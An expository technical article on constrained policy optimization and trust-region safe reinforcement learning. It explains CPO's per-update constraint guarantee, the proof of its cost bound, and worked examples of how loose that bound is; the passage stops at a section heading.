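# Constraint satisfaction at each policy update in constrained policy optimization and trust-region safe reinforcement learning

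## What it means to satisfy a constraint at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for tasks where the agent must also keep some measure of harm under a fixed limit. Many algorithms for such tasks aim to meet the limit by the end of training. The paper claims that under CPO, every intermediate version of the agent's behaviour will also come close to meeting it. Similar claims accompany several later algorithms. What these claims guarantee depends on how "meeting the limit" and a few other terms are defined.

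### Policies, costs and limits

A wheeled robot carries parts across a workshop floor that includes a forbidden area. At each time step, the robot observes the state of the world, such as its own position and speed, and takes an action. It earns reward for progress towards the delivery point. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, so changing the policy means changing the network's parameters. A trajectory, or episode, is one complete run of states and actions. Both the policy and the world involve chance, so a single policy can produce many different trajectories.

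The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in the forbidden area and 0 for every step elsewhere. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks built around costs of this kind. Some of its hazards are circles on the ground that don't physically block the robot, so the cost is the only sign that it should stay out.

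The cost return is the sum of these costs over one trajectory. CPO's theory uses a discounted sum, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Discounting keeps the total finite even for endless trajectories, but it also makes late harm count for little. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step visit to the forbidden area at the start adds about 9.6 to the cost return, while the same visit 200 steps later adds about 1.3.

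J_C(π) stands for the expected cost return of policy π, its average over all the trajectories the policy might produce. J(π) is the same thing for reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines the ingredients so far (states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and one or more costs) with a cost limit d, and poses the problem:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

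A policy that meets the condition is feasible. Ray and colleagues leave out the discounting in their experiments and sum over finite episodes, so a limit of d = 25 would let the robot spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazards.

A cost limit states the safety requirement directly, whereas subtracting a penalty from the reward requires choosing a penalty weight, which is difficult. In one of the CPO experiments, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a narrower safe zone. Achiam and colleagues found that policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 incurred massive costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot check before training which weight corresponds to the level of safety they want.

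### The training loop and CPO's promise

Training produces a sequence of policies, π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on. The algorithm runs the current policy π_k to collect a batch of trajectories, uses them to estimate how changing the network's parameters would affect reward and cost, and makes a small change to get π_{k+1}. It then repeats the process with π_{k+1}. Achiam (2021) stresses in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that data collection and policy updates depend closely on each other, because each update relies on data gathered by the latest policy and the resulting policy determines what data come next.

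During training, the robot runs every intermediate policy. If one bad update sends it through the forbidden area, it will keep driving there for a whole batch of trajectories before the next update can correct the policy.

Violating a constraint during training does no harm in a simulator, but it might on a factory floor. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm that could damage itself, the plant or people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world because they thought interactions between people and AI systems would be hard to simulate. In robotics, though, simulation has worked rather well. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone entirely in simulation, then ran them on the hardware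 with no further learning. In a project like that, a violation during training hurts nobody, and the final policy is what matters. The practical case for safety at every update therefore rests on tasks where the data have to come from real machines or real people.

Those tasks require an algorithm to be safe throughout training, not only at the end. The usual alternative to CPO, the Lagrangian or primal-dual approach, does not guarantee this. It subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward, raising the weight when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost falls below d, so it increases the penalty only after a violation. In Achiam and colleagues' experiment on the circle task with the four-legged robot, the primal-dual method kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. CPO instead recalculates the trade-off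 between reward and cost at each update.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" claims in its abstract that CPO offers "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", a claim about the expected cost of each policy that training produces. Elsewhere, the paper drops "near" and describes CPO as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training. The wording varies because the paper first derives an idealized update that keeps every policy within the cost limit d, provided the initial policy is within it. That update may take very small steps, so CPO replaces it with one that takes larger steps, for which the paper proves that the expected cost is at most d plus a slack term.

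Other researchers are more skeptical of the claim. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists CPO as having no theoretical safety guarantee, either during training or after convergence. Mestres and colleagues write that CPO and several related methods generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout learning. Even Achiam's thesis, which repeats the original claim, reports that approximation errors keep CPO from satisfying constraints on harder tasks. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a theorem about an exact update can be correct even when a running implementation violates the constraints.

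### Predicting the cost of a policy nobody has run

To keep π_{k+1} within the limit, the algorithm has to predict its cost from trajectories of π_k. The basic tool is the cost advantage, which measures how much more expected cost an action brings than the current policy's average action in the same state:

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s).

Here V_C(s) is the expected future cost from state s under the current policy, and Q_C(s, a) is the expected future cost if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. If the robot is beside the forbidden area with an expected future cost of 2, and turning into the area would raise that to 5, then turning in has a cost advantage of 3. A positive cost advantage means the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state. Steering away has a negative cost advantage. In any state, the advantages average to zero when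 weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

It also matters how often the robot finds itself in each state. The discounted state distribution records this:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

This is the share of discounted time that the robot spends in state s. The superscript distinguishes it from the cost limit d. In the workshop, J_C(π) is the share of discounted time that the robot spends in the forbidden area, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 5 means the robot may spend at most 5% of its discounted time there.

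With these two pieces, an identity that Achiam and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford gives the exact change in cost between an old policy π and a new one π′:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_C(s, a), with states drawn from d^π′ and actions from π′.

The advantages are those of the old policy, which has already run, but the states are the ones the new policy would visit, and it has not run yet. CPO uses the old policy's states instead, and the resulting estimate is called a surrogate. The surrogate works well for a small change, since a robot that acts almost as before will visit almost the same places. A large change could take the robot into a part of the workshop that the old trajectories don't cover.

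The algorithm therefore needs a measure of how much a policy has changed, and the theory uses two. Total variation divergence is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities in a state. If the old policy turned left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new one does so with 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

Σ_a π′(a|s) log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ),

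which comes to about 0.020 here. KL reacts strongly when a rare action becomes common: moving from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.89 and 0.11 also has a total variation of 0.1, but its KL divergence is about 0.17. A result called Pinsker's inequality links the two measures, since total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence. In the left-or-right example the inequality is almost exact (0.1 against 0.1003). The link is useful because the bounds on cost come most naturally in total variation, while the algorithms control KL.

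Trust-region algorithms such as CPO choose each new policy from a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most some small number δ. The average is taken over the states that the current policy visits, so the new policy can differ greatly in states that are rarely visited. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the robot spends 1% of its discounted time in one corner of the workshop. The probability of an action in that corner could rise from 37% to 100% without the policy leaving the trust region, as long as nothing changed elsewhere. If the corner borders the forbidden area, such a change could lead the robot into it.

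### Three things "the constraint holds" can mean

Suppose three robots have a limit of 5 steps in the forbidden area per episode, without discounting. The first stays out in 95 episodes out of 100 and spends 100 steps inside in each of the other five. The second spends exactly 5 steps inside in every episode. The third never goes in.

If the constraint applies to the average over one policy's trajectories, all three robots satisfy it. CMDPs define constraints this way, and CPO's claim uses the same definition. The constraint is on the true average, which a batch of trajectories can only estimate. The estimate can be badly off for the gambler, because a batch of 20 episodes has about a 36% chance of containing no visit to the forbidden area.

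If the constraint must hold for each trajectory, the gambler fails. Wachi and colleagues write this version as requiring the cost return to stay under the limit with probability 1. A chance constraint is softer and allows a small share of trajectories to violate the limit. Mestres and colleagues, for instance, consider a robot that must stay in a safe set for a whole episode with at least a chosen probability.

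If the constraint applies to each action and prohibits any entry into the forbidden area, a policy that cuts a corner through it fails too. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects such step-by-step limits with planetary exploration and healthcare. Shields are also commonly used to enforce these limits. A shield checks each action before the robot executes it, both in training and in later use, and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Its guarantee covers every action taken, but depends on the shield's model of the danger. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many designs require this model in advance.

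A per-update claim requires every policy in the sequence to satisfy the constraint. Ray and colleagues recommend tracking the average cost over the whole of training, which is useful but less strict. With a limit of 5, a run that alternates between policies with a cost of 0 and policies with a cost of 10 has an average cost of 5, which meets the limit even though half of its policies exceed it.

A limit in one of the three senses sometimes implies a limit in another. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit per trajectory becomes a limit per step if the robot keeps track of its remaining budget: after three steps in the forbidden area it has two left, and when the budget reaches zero it may not enter again. An expected-cost limit can also bound the share of trajectories that enter the forbidden area, because the probability of ever entering is never larger than the expected number of steps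 inside. A limit of 0.05 expected steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes include a visit, but a limit of 5 gives no useful bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Discounting further weakens the link between a cost limit and the chance constraint it is meant to enforce. Mestres and colleagues calculate by how much. For episodes of 500 steps and γ = 0.99, their formula gives a factor of about 30, so a designer who sets the limit for a 1% chance of leaving the safe set is guaranteed only that the chance is at most about 30%. Tightening the cost limit fixes this but makes the robot more cautious.

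## The proof behind CPO's guarantee and its premises

CPO's guarantee comes from a bound on the surrogate's error. The surrogate uses states visited by the old policy, so the proof has to bound how much the new policy's states can differ and how much cost the surrogate can miss as a result. Achiam and colleagues prove such a bound for any two policies, then apply it to the policies before and after a CPO update.

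### The surrogate's error

The proof starts from the exact identity for the change in cost, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved in a few lines. Suppose the robot runs π′ while we keep the old policy's cost forecasts, V_C. At step t it pays a cost c_t and moves from state s_t to s_{t+1}. The quantity

c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

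is the amount by which that step turned out more expensive than forecast, and its average over the possible next states is the cost advantage A_C(s_t, a_t). Now multiply each step's quantity by γ^t and add them all up. Every forecast after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. What remains is the total discounted cost minus V_C(s_0), which on average equals J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

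Write Ā(s) for the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state s:

Ā(s) = Σ_a π′(a|s) A_C(s, a).

It is zero wherever the new policy acts like the old one. The identity then reads

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π′(s) Ā(s).

The surrogate, L(π′), has d^π(s) in place of d^π′(s). Its error is the difference between the two:

J_C(π′) − L(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s [d^π′(s) − d^π(s)] Ā(s).

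This error can hide a real danger. Suppose the robot normally drives along a main aisle, and a side aisle runs next to the forbidden area. The old policy never enters the side aisle, though it would drive carefully there. The new policy turns into the side aisle with probability 0.01 at each step, then stays there and cuts across the forbidden area at every step. Turning in has a cost advantage of zero because that advantage is calculated as if the old policy drove afterwards. Cutting across has a cost advantage of 1, but the surrogate gives it no weight because the old policy never visits the side aisle. The surrogate therefore predicts no change in cost, while with γ = 0.9 the expected cost rises from 0 to about 0.83.

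To limit the error, the proof uses Hölder's inequality, which in this case means that a sum of products is at most the sum of the absolute values of one factor times the largest absolute value of the other:

|J_C(π′) − L(π′)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ × ε_C.

Here ‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ is the sum over states of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and ε_C = max_s |Ā(s)|. Hölder's inequality also allows other norms for the two factors, which Achiam and colleagues suggest might lead to useful new bounds.

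Theorem 1 in the CPO paper is more general, because it allows any function of the state in place of the old policy's forecasts V_C. Using the new policy's own value function would eliminate the error, but computing it for every candidate policy would take too much computation. The size of ε_C thus reflects how badly the old policy's forecasts fit the new policy.

### How far the visited states can shift

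Lemma 3 of the CPO paper limits the shift in states by the average change in the policy:

‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × the average of D_TV(s), with states drawn from d^π,

where D_TV(s) is the total variation divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state s.

To see why, imagine two robots that start in the same place, one running π and the other π′, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. When both are in state s, they choose different actions with probability D_TV(s). They stay in the same state until they split by choosing different actions. In the worst case they never meet again, so all the discounted time after the split counts as a difference. The chance of a split at each step is at most the average D_TV over the states that the old policy visits at that step. Multiplying each chance by the discounted time left after the split and adding the results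 gives at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV. The factor of 2 appears because a split removes probability from one state and adds it to another. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) use this kind of matching in one of their proofs in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which introduced TRPO, the algorithm without cost limits that CPO extends.

Achiam and colleagues prove the lemma with matrices. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under π. They show that

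d^π′ − d^π = γ (I − γP_π′)⁻¹ (P_π′ − P_π) d^π.

The rightmost factor is the distribution of states the robot visits under the old policy. Multiplying it by P_π′ − P_π gives the change in where the robot goes in a single step. The absolute values of that change add up to at most twice the average D_TV. Multiplying by the inverse matrix then carries the change through the rest of the trajectory, which multiplies this total by at most 1/(1 − γ).

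In the side-aisle example, the average D_TV is 0.01, so the lemma limits the shift to 0.18. The true shift is about 0.165, so the lemma is nearly exact here. Together with Hölder's inequality it gives

J_C(π′) ≤ L(π′) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × the average of D_TV(s),

which the CPO paper calls Corollary 2. In the example this allows a cost of 1.8, about twice the true 0.83. Most of the excess comes from the Hölder step. The differences d^π′(s) − d^π(s) add up to zero, so adding a constant to Ā(s) would not change the error, but it would change ε_C. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, exploit this by replacing the largest absolute value with half the gap between the largest and smallest values. That change lowers the bound in the example to 0.9.

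### From total variation to Proposition 2

CPO's trust region limits the average KL divergence, so the proof must convert this limit into a bound on the average total variation distance, D_TV. Pinsker's inequality gives D_TV(s) ≤ √(D_KL(s)/2) in each state. By Jensen's inequality, the average of these square roots over states is at most the square root of the average of D_KL(s)/2. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average D_TV is therefore at most √(δ/2).

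CPO's update also requires L(π_{k+1}) ≤ d. Substituting both limits into Corollary 2 gives Proposition 2:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where

ε_C = max_s | Σ_a π_{k+1}(a|s) A_C(s, a) |,

with the cost advantages taken relative to π_k. The second term is the slack. It contains 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because the cost return adds up costs over time and once because a change in the policy can keep affecting which states the robot visits.

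The proof uses KL divergence only to bound total variation from above. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) points out that any other divergence at least as large as the average KL would preserve the guarantee. The bound can be very loose, however. In the side-aisle example, the old policy gives zero probability to turning in, so the KL divergence is infinite even though the total variation is 0.01. A trust region would rule out that update, but not a similar one in which the old policy already turned in occasionally.

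The quantity ε_C is hard to work with because it depends on the new policy, so the slack is unknown before the update is chosen. It is also a maximum over all states, including those no trajectory has visited. In the example, the side aisle alone determines ε_C, and the old policy's data contain nothing about that aisle. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016), an earlier note containing Lemma 3 and half of Theorem 1, discusses the same problem for rewards. It suggests using either a worst-case bound, which may make the steps too conservative, or a reasonable guess, which may let performance get worse.

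The same argument with the inequality reversed limits how much reward an update can lose. For a trust-region update without a cost constraint, Proposition 1 states that

J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k) ≥ −√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the counterpart of ε_C for reward. The proof relies on π_k being one of the allowed choices. Staying put has an average advantage of zero, so the best choice must have an average advantage of at least zero under the old policy's states, and only the error term can make the true change negative.

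### What CPO tightened

Kakade and Langford had already bounded the effect of an update on reward, but only when the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α at each step and a different policy with probability α. Neural-network updates don't produce mixtures like this.

Schulman and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary policies. They replaced α with the largest total variation divergence in any state, which gives an error term of

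4γ max|A| α² / (1 − γ)²,

where max|A| is the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, had derived a similar bound, which also depended on the largest policy change in any state. The older version of Lemma 3, which *Muesli* (2021) uses to rederive the TRPO bound, likewise has the largest D_TV where CPO has the average.

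Computing that maximum requires knowing every state. Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the KL divergence in every state created too many constraints, so they limited the average instead, which they called a "heuristic approximation". Lemma 3 justified this heuristic by proving that limiting the average is enough for a worst-case bound.

In the earlier example of the rarely visited corner, D_TV is 0.63 in the corner but averages 0.0063 over the robot's states. When the policy changes this unevenly, CPO's error term is at least 100 times smaller than TRPO's.

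However, the bound based on average KL divergence tightens more slowly as the trust region shrinks. TRPO's error term shrinks in proportion to the KL divergence, provided the divergence is small in every state. If ε_C stays the same, the slack in Proposition 2 shrinks only with the square root of the average KL divergence, so halving the slack requires a trust region a quarter of the size. A small average KL divergence also does not force ε_C to be small. CPO removed the maximum over states from only one of the two factors, since ε_C is still such a maximum.

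Several people arrived at the average at around the same time. Achiam and colleagues credit Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent bound. Metelli and colleagues, whose group includes the main contributors to the 2013 paper, adopted the average in their 2021 version and noted that the CPO paper had already given a similar derivation.

### The update that truly keeps the limit

The idealized update that CPO replaces puts the error term inside the constraint:

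J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average of A_C) + β_k √(average KL) ≤ d.

The average of A_C uses states from π_k and actions from the new policy. If the coefficient β_k is at least √2 γε_C/(1 − γ)² for every candidate policy, the left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the new policy's true cost. Any policy that meets the constraint therefore keeps its true cost within the limit, with no slack. A similar penalty in the objective ensures that expected reward never falls.

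This update always has a solution if the initial policy is feasible. Staying at π_k incurs no penalty and has an average cost advantage of zero, so the left side is J_C(π_k), which is within the limit. The next policy is therefore feasible, and so is every policy after it.

Achiam and colleagues trace this update's small steps to the penalties, which are steep when γ is close to 1. A short calculation shows how severe the problem can be. To choose β_k in advance, one needs a value of ε_C that covers every candidate. Achiam's 2016 note uses the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions, and M can stand for the same quantity for cost. For an average KL divergence of κ:

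- The new policy can lower the surrogate cost by at most √(2κ) M/(1 − γ).
- The penalty adds √(2κ) γM/(1 − γ)², which is γ/(1 − γ) times as much.

For any γ above 0.5, the penalty is larger than the greatest possible reduction, so a policy exactly at the limit cannot change. The penalty in the objective also exceeds any possible gain in reward, so with these coefficients training never changes the initial policy.

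A smaller coefficient would let the policy change somewhat, but proving it valid would require a limit on how much the policy changes in every state. TRPO's theoretical penalty includes such a limit, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence instead of its square root, so small steps are still worthwhile. But Schulman and colleagues wrote that the coefficient derived from their theory would make the steps "very small".

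CPO's actual update drops the penalties and limits the average KL divergence directly:

maximize the average of A(s, a)
subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average of A_C) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ.

A(s, a) is the advantage for reward. The designer now controls the step size through δ, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01 in all their experiments. But the constraint now applies only to the predicted cost, so the true cost can exceed the limit by as much as the prediction error.

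The update could also require the predicted cost to be at most d minus the slack, which would guarantee that the new policy satisfies the true constraint. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) gives a similar condition for a related algorithm, with a safety margin large enough to guarantee feasibility. When costs cannot be negative, however, using a margin works only if the slack is smaller than the limit.

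### The premises

Proposition 2 is a correct theorem about an idealized update. It depends on the following premises:

- **The cost advantages are exact.** In practice, CPO estimates them with a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost. Achiam's 2016 note shows how to account for such errors in the reward bound: if the estimated advantage can be off by c(s) in state s, the bound needs an extra penalty of 2c(s) × D_TV(s) inside the average over states. The same reasoning works for cost, but Proposition 2 has no such term. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limits on the probability of a high cost return, and they note that their bounds, like CPO's, leave out estimation error.
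- **The averages are exact too.** The theorem uses the true state distribution of π_k and its true expected cost. An error in the estimate of J_C(π_k) weakens the guarantee by the same amount. If a batch happens to miss the gambler robot's rare visits to the forbidden area, the update treats the full limit as room to spare.
- **The new policy meets both constraints of the update.** It does not have to be the best policy that does so. The proof uses only the limit on predicted cost and the limit on average KL, so a mediocre solution gets the same cost guarantee as the optimal one. The running algorithm, however, solves a simplified version of the problem and checks the constraints on sampled data, so it may return a policy that breaks them.
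- **Costs are bounded and discounted.** Without bounded costs, ε_C could be infinite. As γ approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² grows without limit, so the proposition offers nothing for limits on undiscounted episode costs, such as those in Ray and colleagues' benchmark.
- **The update has a solution.** Some policy in the trust region must have a predicted cost of at most d.

The paper's proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas its simulated robots have continuous ones. This gap matters little, because Schulman and colleagues say that their theorem extends easily to continuous spaces by replacing sums with integrals, and Yan proves conditional bounds on reward and cost for a class of state and action spaces that includes continuous ones. Yan's bounds, too, rely on the true advantages and the true state distribution.

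The estimation premises are the hardest to satisfy, since a learning algorithm has only samples. The premise that a solution exists can fail even when every estimate is perfect.

### What happens after a violation

The slack does not accumulate across updates. CPO's constraint includes the current policy's cost, so if π_k exceeds the limit d by 2, the next policy's predicted cost must be at least 2 lower. Proposition 2 then bounds the next policy's true cost relative to d, as before. The thousandth update therefore has the same form of guarantee as the first, whether or not the policies in between were feasible.

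Proposition 1 instead bounds the loss of reward relative to the previous policy, so small losses could in principle add up over many updates. Achiam and colleagues write that CPO inherits the proposition, but it applies to CPO only while the current policy is feasible. The proof requires that the update be allowed to stay at π_k, and CPO's constraint forbids that when π_k is over the cost limit. The update may then have to give up more reward than Proposition 1 permits in order to bring the cost down, which is the right priority for a safety method.

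CPO faces a more serious difficulty when no policy in the trust region has a low enough predicted cost. Under Proposition 2, even an exact update can produce a policy that exceeds d, and the next update may be unable to undo the excess. Infeasible policies can therefore arise without the approximation errors to which Achiam and colleagues attribute them. Within one trust region, the predicted cost can fall by at most √(2δ) M/(1 − γ). If ε_C is as large as M, the excess that Proposition 2 allows is γ/(1 − γ) times that amount, or 99 times for γ = 0.99. This comparison shows that the proposition cannot rule the problem out, but it does not indicate how often CPO gets stuck, because it sets the worst possible update against the best possible correction and assumes advantages of similar size before and after.

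When the update has no solution, Proposition 2 does not apply, and CPO takes a recovery step that only tries to lower the cost. Corollary 2 still provides a weaker bound if that step is exact. The lowest predicted cost in the trust region is never above J_C(π_k), so the new policy's true cost is at most J_C(π_k) plus the slack. But this bound starts from the previous policy's cost instead of from d, so the permitted excess over d can grow across a series of recovery steps. Tangri and Calliess state that the worst-case bounds for their own method cover neither of its two kinds of recovery update.

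## How large a violation the CPO bound permits

Under Proposition 2, an exact CPO update can exceed the cost limit d by at most √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)². Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. At those settings the slack is

0.1414 × 0.995 × ε_C / 0.000025 ≈ 5,629 ε_C.

That limit is useful only if it is below the largest cost an episode could incur. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200. With d = 10, the slack must therefore be below 190 for the proposition to rule anything out, which requires ε_C to be below about 0.034.

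This condition is hard to meet because ε_C is a maximum over states. In the earlier workshop example, turning into the forbidden area from a state beside it had a cost advantage of 3. If the new policy makes that turn 1.2 percentage points more often, ε_C exceeds 0.034, even if the policy changes in no other state.

The threshold for ε_C, below which the proposition is informative, varies between tasks. In the circle tasks, Achiam and colleagues add to each step's cost a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which raises the largest possible total to 400 and the threshold to about 0.069. In their shortest task, a simple robot has 15 steps to collect apples while avoiding eight bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. The total cost cannot exceed 8, so the threshold is about 0.0014.

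The CPO paper reports no measured values of ε_C. A batch of trajectories could give only a lower estimate, because ε_C is a maximum over all states, including those the robot did not visit. Such an estimate could show that the slack is too large to be useful, but not that it is small.

At these settings, the proof also allows a larger shift in visited states than is possible. The absolute differences between two distributions add up to at most 2, but Lemma 3 and Pinsker's inequality together give a limit of

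2γ/(1 − γ) × √(δ/2) ≈ 28.

Replacing 28 with 2 lowers the slack to 400 ε_C and raises the threshold for d = 10 to 0.475. However, the resulting bound no longer contains δ, so the trust region can tighten it only by reducing ε_C. Lemma 3 restricts the visited states only if δ is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times smaller than CPO's value.

A designer could instead choose δ to get the slack they want. For ε_C = 0.1, a slack of 1 requires δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸, which limits the average total variation per update to about 0.00013. At that limit, raising an action's probability evenly from 10% to 50% in every state would take more than 3,000 updates, or about 160 million time steps at CPO's smallest batch size of 50,000.

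### A violation that the surrogate misses

A small example shows that the surrogate's error can be large enough to matter, even when the bound on it is very loose.

A robot makes two decisions per episode, each between a safe action and a risky one. It incurs a cost of 1 at the second decision if it chooses the risky action both times, and no cost otherwise. The old policy takes the risky action with probability 0.10 at each decision, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.145. The KL divergence is about 0.010 at each decision. With γ = 0.99, the true costs are

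- old policy: 0.99 × 0.10² = 0.0099
- new policy: 0.99 × 0.145² = 0.0208.

The surrogate starts from the old cost and adds the effect of changing each decision separately. Changing either decision while the other stays at 0.10 adds 0.99 × 0.045 × 0.10 = 0.0045. Counting this once for each decision gives a surrogate of 0.0188. The true cost is about 11% higher because it also includes the effect of changing both decisions at once, which is 0.99 × 0.045² = 0.0020.

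Suppose the cost limit is 0.019. The old policy is well within it, and the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint, but the new policy's true cost exceeds the limit by almost 10%. Every advantage and probability is exact, so the violation does not come from estimation error.

Proposition 2 allows for this violation, but it also allows for much larger ones. The largest average cost advantage, ε_C = 0.045, occurs at the second decision after a risky first one. The slack is therefore 1,400 × 0.045 = 63, although the cost in this example can never exceed 0.99.

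### Where the bound loses precision

The permitted excess of 63 is about 31,000 times the true error of 0.0020. Replacing each inequality in the proof with the exact quantity shows where this factor comes from:

| Quantity used | Permitted excess | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The trust-region limit, δ = 0.01 | 63 | – |
| The actual average KL divergence, 0.0002 | 8.9 | 7.1 times |
| Pinsker's inequality applied in each state, then averaged | 1.26 | 7.1 times |
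| The actual average total variation, 0.0009 | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| The actual shift in visited states, 0.0009 | 0.0040 | 199 times |
| The actual error | 0.0020 | 2 times |

The average KL divergence is only 0.0002 because CPO's theory treats every episode as endless. After its second decision, the robot stays forever in an end state where the policies do not differ. That state makes up 98% of the robot's discounted time, which lowers the average.

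Lemma 3 adds the most looseness because it assumes that two robots are never in the same state again once they have chosen different actions. Here, they always reach the same end state within two steps. The two factors of 7.1 and the factor of 199 multiply to almost 10,000, which is 1/(1 − γ)². Nearly all the looseness therefore comes from applying a bound for very long tasks to a very short task.

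The factor is not a mistake in the proof. In the side-aisle example, where the robot never came back, the bound before Pinsker's inequality was only about twice the true cost. Proposition 2 must hold in that case too, and its formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound by only a factor of 1.6 here. It can loosen it much more when a rare action becomes common, as happened in the side aisle, where the KL divergence was infinite. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps separate bounds based on total variation and on KL divergence, and uses whichever is smaller.

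Taking the maximum over states also loosens the bound only slightly in this example, because the worst state is the one where the error arises. The refinement by Metelli and colleagues, which uses half the gap between the largest and smallest values, would remove the final factor of 2. In a larger environment, the maximum can loosen the bound much more. Suppose a rare fault, equally likely under both policies, occurs in one episode in a million and gives the robot a further choice in which the risky action costs 10. If the new policy is again 4.5 percentage points more likely to take that action, this adds less than one millionth to the expected cost, but ε_C rises tenfold to 0.45 and the slack rises from 63 to 630.

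### What the bound says about step size

The best defence of Proposition 2 is that it describes how the surrogate's error changes with the size of the step, even if its numerical value is useless. Suppose the new policy in the two-decision example takes only half the step, to a probability of 0.1225:

| | Full step | Half step |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at each decision | 0.0100 | 0.0026 |
| Increase predicted by the surrogate | 0.0089 | 0.0045 |
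| Error of the surrogate | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Slack, with δ equal to that KL divergence | 63 | 16 |

Halving the step halves the predicted increase but cuts the error to a quarter. The slack falls by almost the same factor as the error because ε_C also shrinks with the step. *FERPO* (2026) gives a general explanation. A small policy change limits both the shift in visited states and the expected advantage. The error is at most a constant times their product, so it shrinks with the square of the total variation, or roughly in proportion to the KL divergence.

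A small enough step therefore makes the surrogate's error small compared with the change it predicts, in any environment with bounded costs. This justifies using a trust region. It also makes the figure of 3 × 10⁻⁸ above too pessimistic for a policy that changes evenly across states, because that figure holds ε_C at 0.1 as the steps shrink. If ε_C is 0.1 at CPO's δ and shrinks with the square root of δ, a slack of 1 requires δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still more than 500 times smaller than CPO's setting.

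The formula also shows how the step size δ would have to change with the discount factor γ. Tangri and Calliess, whose own bound contains the same factor, note that it loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks. To keep the slack constant for a fixed ε_C, δ has to shrink with the fourth power of 1 − γ, so moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.995 requires a δ about 16 times smaller. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess set the cost discount factor to 1, where the slack formula divides by zero.

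*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly shows that TRPO's theoretical update keeps the new policy within a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ) of the old one, which shrinks to zero at γ = 1. At γ = 0.995, the radius in total variation is about 0.0006, while a KL divergence of 0.01 permits about 0.07.

Yet Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that TRPO and its variants perform best with discount factors near 1, a range that the existing bounds do not justify. In CPO's experiments, the cost generally settled near the limit instead of hundreds of units above it. The case for δ = 0.01 is therefore empirical, because the theory supports small steps but does not show that 0.01 is small enough.

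### Tighter bounds

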